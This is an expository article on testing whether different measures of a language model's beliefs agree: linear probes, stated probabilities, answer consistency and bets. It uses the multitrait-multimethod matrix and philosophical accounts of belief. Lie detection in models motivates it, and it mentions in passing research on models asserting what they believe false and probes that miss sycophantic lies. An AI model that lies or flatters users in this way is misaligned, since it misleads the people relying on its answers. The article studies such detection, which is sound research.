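# Testing whether different measures of a language model's beliefs agree

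## Why one measure of a model's belief is not enough

Measuring a language model's beliefs means trying to find out which statements the model takes to be true, and how strongly. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its reply from them. Researchers can therefore look for a belief in what the model writes, in what it chooses, or in its activations. Much of the interest in measuring beliefs comes from work on deception. A lie is an assertion that the speaker takes to be false, so telling a model's lie from an honest mistake requires some measure of what the model took to be true.

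Several such measures exist, and Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) note in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* that studies often treat them as interchangeable. This can be tested. Psychologists faced the same problem with intelligence, honesty and other traits that nobody can observe directly, and by 1959 they had a method for addressing it.

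Suppose a researcher uses four methods to test whether a model believes the statement "Oslo lies further north than Stockholm". The researcher asks how likely the statement is to be true, and the model answers 60%. The researcher then offers a bet that wins 2 points if the statement is true and loses 1 point if it is false, and the model declines. When the researcher asks the question in ten different wordings, the model answers "yes" seven times. A classifier applied to the model's activations labels the statement "true". Together, these results don't give a single clear answer about what the model believes.

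The refusal to bet seems inconsistent with the other results. If *p* is the probability that the statement is true, the bet gains 2*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than zero whenever *p* is above one third. This betting threshold, 33.3%, is the degree of belief at which the bet becomes worth taking, given its payoffs. (Degree of belief means how likely the model takes the statement to be, from 0 to 1, which may differ from what it says.) At 60% the bet would gain 0.8 points on average, so the refusal, taken at face value, puts the model's degree of belief below a third. The other two results don't correspond to specific degrees of belief. Answering "yes" seven times out of ten does not imply a degree of belief of 70%, since a model with a degree of belief of 0.6 that always gave the likelier answer would answer "yes" every time. The label "true" fits anything from a slight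 lean to near certainty.

The case is invented, but its core comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), which asks whether a model that gives an event a 60% probability and then rejects a bet on it at 2:1 has a coherent belief at all. Smolin and Wilder found such mismatches much less often in the most capable models than in weaker ones. That is encouraging, but they could discover this only by comparing many answers.

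### Four measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label such as true or false. The researcher gives the model many statements known to be true or false, records the activations, and fits a rule that separates the two groups using only those activations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use a probe to sort statements into true, false and neither, and interpret these labels as belief, disbelief and suspended belief. But a probe may use any difference between the two groups of training statements. If the true statements are also more familiar, the probe may be detecting familiarity instead of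 truth.

A stated probability is the number or verbal label that a model gives when asked how likely something is. It is the easiest measure to obtain and the easiest to misread, because researchers use the term for two different quantities: the probability that a given statement is true, and the model's confidence that its own answer is correct. If a model answers "no" to the Oslo question and is 90% confident in that answer, its degree of belief in the statement is about 10%. Researchers also disagree about how far to trust these numbers. Dies and colleagues prefer probes partly because prompted judgments can shift with the wording and the conversation, whereas Smolin and Wilder found that, in strong models, a single stated probability predicts most of the model's later decisions.

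Answer consistency is how often the model gives the same answer across rewordings or repeated samples of a question. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Ghosh and colleagues, for instance, drew ten answers to each question and measured how far they differed in meaning. Consistent answers are meant to indicate a firm belief, but they can also come from a general response bias, since some models answer "yes" to nearly anything. Inconsistent answers may be the result of one badly worded question.

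Of the four measures, bets and choices have been used longest to measure human belief. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the standard procedure, which is to offer somebody a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. The choice shows which they think is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works for a model, since it cannot receive the dollar and may not care about it. Smolin and Wilder partly avoid this problem by writing the payoffs into the prompt as points and asking the model whether to accept. A bet that wins *r* points or loses 1 is worth accepting if the probability of winning is above 1/(*r* + 1), so they lower this threshold from 33.3% to 5% by raising the prize from 2 points to 19. The results still depend on more than belief. Models often required a higher probability when the same decision was framed as a bet, which might be an error or ordinary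 risk aversion. The refusal in the Oslo case could also be only caution.

### Why there is no answer key

Checking the measures against the right answer doesn't show which one best measures the model's belief, because accuracy compares a measure with the world, not with the model. The probe was right that Oslo lies further north than Stockholm, by a little over half a degree of latitude, but that doesn't show that the model believes it. If the model had mistakenly learned that Stockholm is further north, a perfect measure of its belief would give "false", and an accuracy score would count that as an error. A probe that labelled every statement correctly would be excellent for checking facts, but it would be a poor measure of belief because it would miss the model's mistaken beliefs.

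Calibration and discrimination are more refined scores, and both are useful, but they have the same limit. Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, of all the statements to which a well-calibrated model gives a 60% probability, about 60% are true. Discrimination measures how well a score separates true statements from false ones, or right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often report it as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

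A confidence measure can be well calibrated and still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who gives the historical average every day, which is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. They tested models on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. Recalibrated stated confidence had the smaller calibration error, but agreement among repeated answers separated right from wrong about twice as well, because the stated figures stayed close to the average.

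How well a model discriminates can also depend on the test. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) compared 20 models on two tests. In one, the model chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. In the other, it gave a confidence from 0 to 100 on a general-knowledge exam. The correlation between how well models discriminated on the two tests was zero. A researcher who used only one test would have been fairly confident in a ranking that the other test would not have reproduced.

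*Telling FIBS*, a 2026 paper on catching models that assert what they believe to be false, needs a way to establish what a model believes. The paper concedes that it is "difficult to say in general whether a model believes something" and then stipulates when a model will count as believing a statement. One sufficient condition is that the model predicts its training text well and could not do so without having absorbed the statement. Stipulating this is a sensible way to proceed, but the condition is another indirect measure of belief and needs checking as much as the others do.

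Other sciences have also had to judge their measures without knowing the true values. In *The Method in Multitrait-Multimethod (MT-MM)*, the psychologist Donald Fiske (1997) gives the example of temperature, which physicists can measure in about twenty ways. The methods agree very well, and physics explains why each one works. Fiske thought that psychology had no comparable theory, and that until it did, the best available evidence was whether different methods agreed. Measuring belief in language models is in the same position or a worse one, because philosophers still dispute what would count as a model believing anything.

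### What agreement has to look like

Psychologists call a property like this a construct, which they infer from several measures because they cannot observe it directly. Statistical models often represent a construct as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity assumed to produce the observed scores. Smolin and Wilder treat belief this way, as one hidden number per case that each of the language model's answers reflects with some noise.

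Agreement is usually measured by correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1 they do so perfectly, at 0 there is no such tendency, and at −1 one falls as the other rises. (A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores.) Correlation needs many cases, so it can't be used to settle the Oslo example alone. It also ignores constant shifts. Suppose a model, offered a series of bets at different odds, always bets as if statements were 30 percentage points less likely than it states. The two measures would correlate perfectly over a thousand statements but still contradict each other on Oslo.

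Before comparing two measures, researchers should check that each is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when repeated or given in an equivalent form. An unreliable measure cannot correlate strongly with anything, so a low correlation between a probe and a stated probability may only mean that one of them is noisy. The evidence on the reliability of stated confidence is mixed. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small models for their confidence once as a number and once as a verbal label, and the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.13. This was partly because 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate. Larger models seem to do better. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared differently worded requests for confidence and found that bigger models gave steadier figures.

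Reliability is not enough, since a measure can give the same wrong result every time. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods that are meant to measure the same construct. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats the difference between reliability and validity as a matter of degree. Both are agreement between methods, but the methods are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Ten rewordings of the Oslo question are similar methods, so agreement among them mainly shows reliability. A probe and a bet are much less alike, so their agreement would be stronger evidence of validity.

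People tend to check only that measures of the same construct agree. Campbell and Fiske's main point was that a measure also needs discriminant validity, which means it should not agree strongly with measures meant to capture different constructs. In the 1920s psychologists tried to measure "social intelligence" as a distinct ability. Fiske recalls that the scores correlated so highly with general intelligence that social intelligence could not count as a separate trait.

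### Several traits and several methods at once

The two requirements interact because any score depends on both the thing measured and the method used to measure it. The variation that comes from the method is called method variance. Psychologists had known since 1920 that people who rate others let a general impression influence every rating, which is called the halo effect. In one set of ratings, teachers' scores for intelligence correlated at .63 with their scores for voice quality, although nobody believed the two traits were so closely linked. With only one method, researchers cannot tell how much of such a correlation comes from the people being rated and how much from the raters.

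Campbell and Fiske therefore asked researchers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and to put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The theory of construct validity was already in print, but according to Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, it lacked a procedure that researchers could use.

One of their examples shows why the whole table matters. It uses data on 166 people that G. D. Mayo published in 1956. Peers rated each person's intelligence and effort, and both traits were also measured objectively.

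| | Rated intelligence | Rated effort | Measured intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated effort | .66 | | |
| Measured intelligence | .46 | .29 | |
| Measured effort | .46 | .40 | .10 |

Peer ratings of intelligence and effort correlate at .66, but objective measures of the two correlate at only .10, so most of the .66 looks like a halo effect. Someone who had only the ratings would conclude that clever people work hard. Rated intelligence correlates at .46 with measured intelligence, but it also correlates at .46 with measured effort. Someone who studied only intelligence would see the first correlation and report a decent validation. Campbell and Fiske judged that the second seriously weakened an otherwise impressive result. Both mistakes were easy to make at the time, because most studies they found in the literature had reported either one trait with two methods or several traits with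 one.

For a language model, the correlations are calculated across statements instead of people. A correlation of .46 between a probe's output and the model's stated probabilities, over a thousand statements, is equivalent to one cell of Mayo's table. Belief might produce that correlation, but so might familiarity, if familiar statements both push the probe towards "true" and lead the model to state higher probabilities. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher has to measure familiarity by both methods as well, and check whether the two measures of belief correlate more strongly with each other than with the measures of familiarity.

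Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, defend the method's logic but list its weaknesses: raw correlations mix real relationships with measurement error, the original paper offered no formal significance tests, and the line between trait and method is often blurred. As Campbell and Fiske recognized, where that line falls depends partly on what the researcher wants to know. For example, a model's reluctance to bet interferes with measuring its beliefs, but it is the trait of interest when a researcher is studying the model's attitude to risk.

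## Stating in advance what a belief would predict

Suppose a model's bets closely follow its stated probabilities, but a probe trained on its activations agrees with neither. Some philosophers would conclude that the model has beliefs that the probe missed, while others would conclude that nobody has yet found a belief in the model. More data of the same kind won't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what a belief is. A researcher who picks an account of belief after seeing the correlations can nearly always find one that fits them.

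Researchers therefore have to state their account of belief before testing it, including which measures should agree and which results would count against it. Philosophers have variously identified belief with a representation inside the system, a pattern in its behaviour, and a readiness to bet. Sceptics hold that a language model has no beliefs, only responses it has learned separately for different kinds of prompt.

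### Belief as an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein hold that a model has something like a belief if it internally tags a statement as true or false and uses the tag to determine what it writes. They accept that many theories of belief need no such tag, since people explained each other's actions by their beliefs long before anyone could look inside a brain. They want one for a practical reason. When they wrote, in 2024, a model's behaviour gave little evidence of its beliefs, but researchers could read and change any activation and restart the model from exactly the same state. They propose judging the tag by its accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which is a matter of degree.

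Accuracy means that the tags should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. This requires much less than an answer key for every belief. Somebody interpreting a speaker of an unknown language has to assume that the speaker is usually right about whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy. If the tags were wrong even on easy questions, they could not help explain why the model performs well. But on settled questions, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe for accuracy alone and it scored well, but none of their statements contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added statements like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

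Coherence means that the tags should be consistent with one another. A model that tags "Paris is in France" as true should tag its denial as false, and a rewording that keeps the meaning should keep the tag. The tags should also cover combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can check coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but the model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Coherence is not enough either, because a tag that means "most Westerners believe this" can behave in much the same way as one that means "this is true".

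Uniformity means that one decoding rule should work across subjects, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge wanting this partly for convenience. A model might track truth differently in different subjects, but researchers could then read its beliefs only on the subjects they had trained probes for. The evidence available to Herrmann and Levinstein was mildly discouraging, since Marks and Tegmark had found that the pattern of activations separating true from false differed between positively and negatively worded statements about the same cities.

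The most important requirement for comparing measures is use, which means that the model has to rely on the tag when it produces its output. If it does, the probe should predict choices whose success depends on the facts. For example, a model that tags "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true should recommend an umbrella over a newspaper to somebody going out in the rain. The probe should also agree with the stated probability when the model answers sincerely. The two may differ when the prompt tells the model to lie or play a character, because a liar benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does, so relying on the tag doesn't determine what the model will say.

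A good probe could still fail this last standard, because evidence that a model represents something isn't automatically evidence that it will act on it. Goldstein and Levinstein treat internal representations and dispositions to act separately in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) raise the possibility that a representation could meet all four standards and still be what philosophers call an acceptance, which is a willingness to act on a statement without necessarily believing it. A defence lawyer, for example, can accept that a client is innocent and draw consistent conclusions from that without believing it. Friedman and Duede say that beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. This suggests a further prediction, that a probe for belief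 should give the same reading when a prompt makes a mistake more serious but adds no evidence. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can make such fine distinctions, and they think that designing suitable training data would be a research task in itself.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Someone who takes belief to be a pattern in behaviour does not need the probe. According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder take this formulation from Goldstein and Lederman and test whether their one hidden number per case is enough to reconstruct all of the model's answers, as it should be on this view. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) emphasize in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism allows even very simple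 creatures to have beliefs and does not require consciousness or intelligence.

Dispositionalism is a closely related view. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, gives the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. To believe this is to be disposed to say so when asked, to refuse to wear them, to think less of a friend's taste for wearing them, and so on indefinitely. The underlying mechanism doesn't matter as long as it reliably supports this pattern. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act and react as extraverts do, whatever their brain is like. Dispositionalism therefore fits well with the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which psychologists designed for traits of this kind.

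Schwitzgebel also counts conscious experiences among the relevant dispositions, which would make it very hard to establish that a language model believes anything. He therefore defines "belief*", which leaves consciousness out. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on that fact when it is relevant to another question, rarely writes anything that contradicts it, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and keeps doing all this until it meets contrary evidence. Researchers can test each of these conditions with prompts.

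In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element lies two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model worked through the sequence from iron to cobalt, the correct answer. It would be odd to insist that the model either did or did not believe that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel's earlier paper, *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, treats cases like this as in between, so that neither ascribing the belief nor denying it is quite right. A researcher who adopts this account should expect the measures to agree closely on common knowledge and less closely on facts that the model half knows.

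On either version, a model's stated probabilities must fit its choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for this. First, the stated probability should contain all the information about the outcome that affects the model's decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, but recommends a test for only 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 turn out to have the disease, against 10 of the others, the recommendations contained information that the stated probabilities left out. Second, the model's choices should shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. The first condition is not enough alone, because a model that reported random numbers and made random choices would meet it.

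A weakness of this account is that one can explain almost any behaviour by inventing suitable desires. For example, one could say that the model recommended a test for patient 14 because it likes recommending tests for that patient. Yamin and colleagues rule this out by letting the model's preferences depend only on the action and the outcome, not on other details of the case. Anyone else who tests this account needs to adopt a similar restriction before looking at the model's choices.

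Some mismatches are harmless. The dispositions in Schwitzgebel's account of belief hold only when other things are equal, so someone who finds a friend's new dungarees hideous may still say nothing because the friend is sensitive. A probe's disagreement with every other measure would also be harmless. Yamin and colleagues point out that researchers usually train probes on labels they supply themselves, which makes it hard to read the output directly as the model's own belief.

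### Belief as readiness to bet

In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti tied degrees of belief to bets. In the simplest version, your degree of belief in a statement is the highest price you would pay for a ticket worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. If you would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket on Oslo being further north than Stockholm, your degree of belief is 0.6. This account is attractive because it gives the number consequences. Someone who would also pay 60 cents for a ticket on the opposite outcome could spend $1.20 on two tickets that together are certain to return only one dollar.

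Payment can also encourage people to report their degrees of belief honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a scheme that uses the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. A person announces a probability *x* and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the statement is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. If their actual degree of belief is *p*, they expect to receive

*p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²).

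The slope of this expression is 2(*p* − *x*), so the expected payment is highest when *x* equals *p*. A person trying to make as much money as possible on average therefore does best by answering honestly.

That proviso is the main problem with the betting account, because bets reflect preferences as well as beliefs. Suppose a model counts a lost point λ times as heavily as a gained one. A bet that wins *r* points or loses 1 is worth taking when *pr* > λ(1 − *p*), which means the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) exceed λ/*r*. In the Oslo example, the stated 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5 and the prize was 2 points, so the refusal is consistent with the statement if λ is above 3. Otherwise, the model's degree of belief must be lower than it said.

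More bets can separate the two explanations. The researcher can raise the prize until the model accepts a bet on the statement, at *r*₁ points, and then do the same for its denial, at *r*₂ points. If the model weighs losses in the same way both times, λ is the square root of *r*₁*r*₂, and the odds that the model gives the statement are the square root of *r*₂/*r*₁. A model that starts accepting at 2 points for the Oslo statement and 4.5 points for its denial has a λ of 3 and a degree of belief of 0.6, so its bets match what it said. A λ of 3 raises the betting threshold from 33.3% to 60% for a prize of 2 points, and from 5% to about 13.6% for a prize of 19. But this kind of caution doesn't change which of two statements the model would rather bet on at the same odds, so it can't explain why a model's order of preference among statements differs from the order of its stated probabilities.

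Besides preferences, the bet itself can complicate the measurement. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* is about cases in which betting on something would affect how likely it is. For example, your degree of belief that you will sleep well tonight may differ from your degree of belief that you would sleep well if you had bet $1,000 on it. A model's bet has no effect on the latitude of Oslo, but the offer might still affect the model's estimate. A model might take a prize of 19 points for a one-point stake as a hint that the statement is false, because those look like the odds on an unlikely outcome.

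On a strict betting account of belief, a model's bets have to agree with one another, but its stated probabilities are only reports, which may be insincere. A researcher who expects the stated probabilities to match the bets is also assuming that the reports are sincere, and should write that assumption down.

### Separate responses and no belief

Murray Shanahan argues in *Talking about Large Language Models* that chatting with a language model can create the illusion of talking with a thinking creature. Herrmann and Levinstein quote his reason for denying that a basic language model really knows anything: "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". They reply that this confuses what training rewarded with how the system came to succeed at it. Evolution rewarded humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth, at least some of the time, because it helped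 them do so. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) instead argues that, because belief is a less demanding notion than consciousness, the ordinary practice of ascribing beliefs to these systems is a reason to accept that they have them, though further evidence could overturn it.

Some sceptics doubt that a model's words refer to anything, and even perfect agreement between the measures would not resolve that doubt. Another form of scepticism does make predictions. Yamin and colleagues raise the possibility that a stated probability is just text with no connection to the model's other outputs and decisions. If so, a request for a probability, an offer of a bet and a yes-or-no question would each trigger a response that the model had learned separately.

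A sceptic of this kind should still expect the measures to agree quite often, because all the responses come from training on text about the same world. Suppose a probe and the model's yes-or-no answers are tested on 1,000 statements, half of them true. Each is right about 90% of the time on both the true and the false statements, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on about 82% of the statements and correlate at about .64, simply because both are usually right. The correlation will be about zero among the true statements alone and among the false statements alone. Both measures will be wrong on about 10 of the same statements, whereas they could share as many as 100 mistakes if they reflected a single belief.

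The sceptic therefore predicts that agreement will vanish once researchers remove the part that comes from shared accuracy and shared wording. Shared mistakes are the most interesting evidence against this prediction, though the sceptic can explain some of them. If a misconception is common in the training text, a model could learn it separately for every kind of prompt. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence when the text contains no popular error for the model to copy.

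### The predictions side by side

Correlations can refute the claim that a particular model has beliefs in the sense given by interpretationism or another theory, or the sceptic's claim that the model has only separate responses. The last column of the table refers to these claims, not to the theories of what belief is, which no set of correlations could refute.

| Account | Which pairs must agree | Which disagreements are allowed | What would refute the claim |
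|---|---|---|---|
| Internal representation | Probe and choices that depend on the facts; probe and stated probability in sincere answers | Stated probability departs from the probe when the model lies or plays a role; caution shifts the bets | The probe separates true from false but does not predict choices, or it fails on negations and new subjects |
| Pattern in behaviour | Stated probabilities, repeated answers and choices, all with one another | Lying or role-play that the rest of the pattern explains; a steady aversion to risk; any failure of the probe | No single degree of belief per statement, with fixed preferences, predicts both reports and choices |
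| Readiness to bet | Bets at different odds; bets on a statement and on its denial | Insincere reports; a steady aversion to risk; any failure of the probe | No one set of probabilities and preferences fits the bets |
| Separate responses | None, beyond what shared accuracy and wording produce | Any | Measures still agree, especially in their mistakes, after researchers remove shared accuracy and wording |

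The case at the start of this section, in which bets follow stated probabilities and the probe agrees with neither, has different implications for each row of the table. It counts against an internal representation, or at least against the one the probe found. It supports a pattern in behaviour. It is compatible with a readiness to bet if the bets are consistent with one another. Whether it counts against separate responses depends on how much agreement remains after the researcher allows for accuracy and wording.

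A study can most easily go wrong in the column of allowed disagreements. If researchers can call an answer insincere whenever it doesn't match the probe, no result can count against their hypothesis. They need to decide beforehand which prompts ask the model to lie or play a role, and count a mismatch under any other prompt as a failed prediction.

Role-play also raises the question of whose belief a study is measuring. Smolin and Wilder mention several candidates, including the underlying model, a single conversation with it, and the character it is playing. Suppose a model playing a flat-earther gives a 95% probability that the Earth is flat. If the study is about the underlying model, this statement is acting, and the probe's result may differ from it. The statement is sincere if the study is about the character, who should then bet accordingly.

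The philosophical accounts also don't specify how much agreement is enough. Interpretationists ask for predictions that work well enough, and Schwitzgebel recommends ascribing belief* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand. These standards are reasonable in philosophy, but a study needs a numerical threshold. For instance, a researcher might require bets and stated probabilities to correlate at .5 or more among the true statements and, separately, among the false ones. The exact threshold is debatable, which is a good reason to settle it before seeing the results.

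### What correlations leave out

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) object to validating a measure by its correlations at all. By their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Correlations with other measures don't establish either point. Adding familiarity to the matrix can expose one false source of agreement, but there could always be another that nobody thought to measure. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how the attribute affects the score.

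*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* argues that a model of the differences between people does not, without further evidence, describe a causal process within any one of them. Similarly, suppose that across 1,000 statements, a language model bets more often on those for which it states higher probabilities. It wouldn't follow that raising the model's degree of belief in the Oslo statement would make it bet on Oslo.

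The force of this objection depends on the account of belief. It applies directly to accounts that treat beliefs as internal representations, because they take the belief to be a cause of what the model writes. Schwitzgebel would resist it, because for a dispositionalist the belief is the pattern of dispositions itself and needs no hidden cause. We can still say that someone acted because of a belief, in the same way that we say a glass broke because it was fragile. But Borsboom and colleagues also argue that latent-variable models make consistent sense only if the latent variable is real. A researcher who fits such a model and then describes belief as merely a convenient summary of behaviour needs to respond to that argument.

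The best reply is to change what a model believes while holding everything else as steady as possible, so that researchers don't have to infer causes from correlations alone. Language models suit this unusually well because researchers can give the same model the same prompt with and without the change, and the model carries no memory from one trial to the next. Marks and Tegmark, for example, altered the activations that seemed to represent truth and checked whether the model's true-or-false answers changed.

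The accounts also differ in what they predict about interventions, so these predictions belong in the plan too. If belief is an internal representation, editing that representation should change the model's sincere answers and choices together. If belief is a pattern in behaviour, the natural intervention is to give the model new evidence, and its reports and choices should then change together, whether or not the probe's output changes. On the sceptic's view, an intervention aimed at one response should leave the others roughly unchanged.

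Editing a model's activations may make it more likely to write the word "false" without changing anything that should be called a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein note that the equivalent test is easy for grammar, because changing the representation of "people" from plural to singular should make the model predict "is" instead of "are". Beliefs have no such fixed consequence, so researchers have to look for less direct effects. In Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example, the edit pushes "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and researchers check whether the model now tells somebody to take the newspaper.

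## Building the four measures so that they ask about the same thing

A study of agreement between measures can fail at the design stage if the measures address different questions. Suppose the probe reads the model's activations after a bare sentence, the model states a probability after a page of reasoning, and the bet pays out if the model's own answer is correct. A researcher would learn little about belief from a low correlation between these three measures.

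To avoid this, the researcher first fixes a list of statements, then builds each measure to give one number per statement, which should be higher the more likely the model considers the statement to be true. Each statement, such as "Oslo lies further north than Stockholm", then gets four numbers. Each measure also has its own faults, some of which produce false agreement as easily as false disagreement.

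### The linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of activations for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, each of which gives 4,096 numbers per token. To train a probe, the researcher picks one layer and one token, saves the activations there for every labelled statement, and usually fits a logistic regression. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this version:

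*P*(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *h* is the list of activations for one statement, *μ* is the average of these lists over the training statements, and *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe subtracts the average from each activation, multiplies the result by its weight, adds up the products, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the labels.

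Poulis and colleagues trained a probe with 4,096 weights on 1,116 statements about cities. A probe with more weights than training statements can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones, so its score on those statements doesn't show whether it works, and it has to be tested on new ones.

Most researchers read the last token of the statement, because the model processes text from left to right and only the last token's activations can draw on the whole sentence. The layer is harder to choose. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, use the layer where true and false statements lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Poulis and colleagues found that this layer differs from task to task, and that a bad choice can reverse the probe's answers on some statements. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris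 is in France" were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, they got negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia" almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. A probe would behave like this if it detected whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the word "not". A researcher who chose the first layer with an excellent score on the statements without "not" would have missed this problem, which disappeared in the middle layers.

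Negation has caused trouble for probes before. The failure that Levinstein and Herrmann reported, described in the previous section, persisted when they added training data. Working with LLaMA 30B, a model from 2023, they trained small neural networks on the affirmative version of every test statement, plus 550 labelled negations about companies. The networks still did badly on negated scientific facts. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method from Burns and colleagues that needs no truth labels. It trains a probe on pairs made of a statement and its denial, and it minimises

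(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

where *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two. The first term penalises outputs that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises hedging. But a probe that only detected the word "not" would get a perfect score. Burns and colleagues rescale the activations to hide that difference, but in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests the accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%, which is close to guessing.

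Later results suggest that part of the problem lay in the models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements in six subjects and tested them on negations of the same facts. Every kind of simple probe they used failed in all six subjects on Llama 2 7B and passed in all six on the much more capable Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, although the threshold for passing was generous (any AUROC above 0.5). The reversal in early layers can't explain the older failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed fairly late layers. A kind of probe that handles negation in one model may not do so in another, so researchers should include negations in the training set and test the probes on negations separately for every model.

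The test statements should also cover subjects that don't appear in the training statements. A random split would put statements about Paris in both sets. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, use a strict form of this separation. They asked models whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises, using arguments with 30 different logical structures. They trained each probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every structure. Each time, they chose the layer using only the 29 training structures, since choosing it by test score would amount to training on the test data.

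Even a probe that works on new subjects may fail in new situations. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for Llama 3.3 70B carried over well between five types of truth but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Training the probes on all the types of statement together fixed this, so the narrow training data had caused the failure.

Two controls are essential. The first is to shuffle the labels at random, retrain the probe and test it again. The second is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues used both on probes that predicted whether a model's repeated answers would disagree, not whether a statement was true, but the same reasoning applies to truth probes. They shuffled the labels 20 times and required the real probe to beat the shuffled ones. At the earliest layer where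 their probes for factual questions became useful, the probe failed to beat the words-only classifier in 9 of 11 cases, so its success there may have reflected only the wording of the questions. For a truth probe, the researcher can make the words-only classifier easy to beat by using every city and every country equally often in true and false statements.

Further controls can test more specific explanations for a probe's success. Bao and colleagues replaced the model's weights with random numbers, and the AUROC of their probes fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes had relied on something the model learned in training. Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and left only the conclusion. Their probe's AUROC fell from 0.962 but was still 0.817, so much of its success came from how plausible the conclusion sounded by itself.

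The labels used to train a probe depend on what the researcher knows, and no control removes that dependence. Suppose the training set includes 20 popular misconceptions that the model shares, all correctly labelled "false". Training will push the probe towards anything that sets these statements apart, such as sounding like pub trivia, and away from what the model takes to be true. It's safer to train on statements that any capable model would get right and keep the misconceptions for testing. Using the tested model's own answers to select the training statements would build some agreement between the probe and the answers into the study.

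The probe's output also isn't a degree of belief, although it runs from 0 to 1. If the model is about 70% sure of a group of training statements, and 95% of them are true, logistic regression will give that group scores of about 0.95. The order of the scores is more trustworthy than their size, which is a reason to use rank correlations.

### The stated probability

The researcher can ask the model to state a probability as a number, a verbal label or a comparison. Smolin and Wilder asked for a number between 0 and 1 in a fixed format that a program could read. In other prompts they offered five labels from "Very unlikely" to "Very likely", or five ranges of probability.

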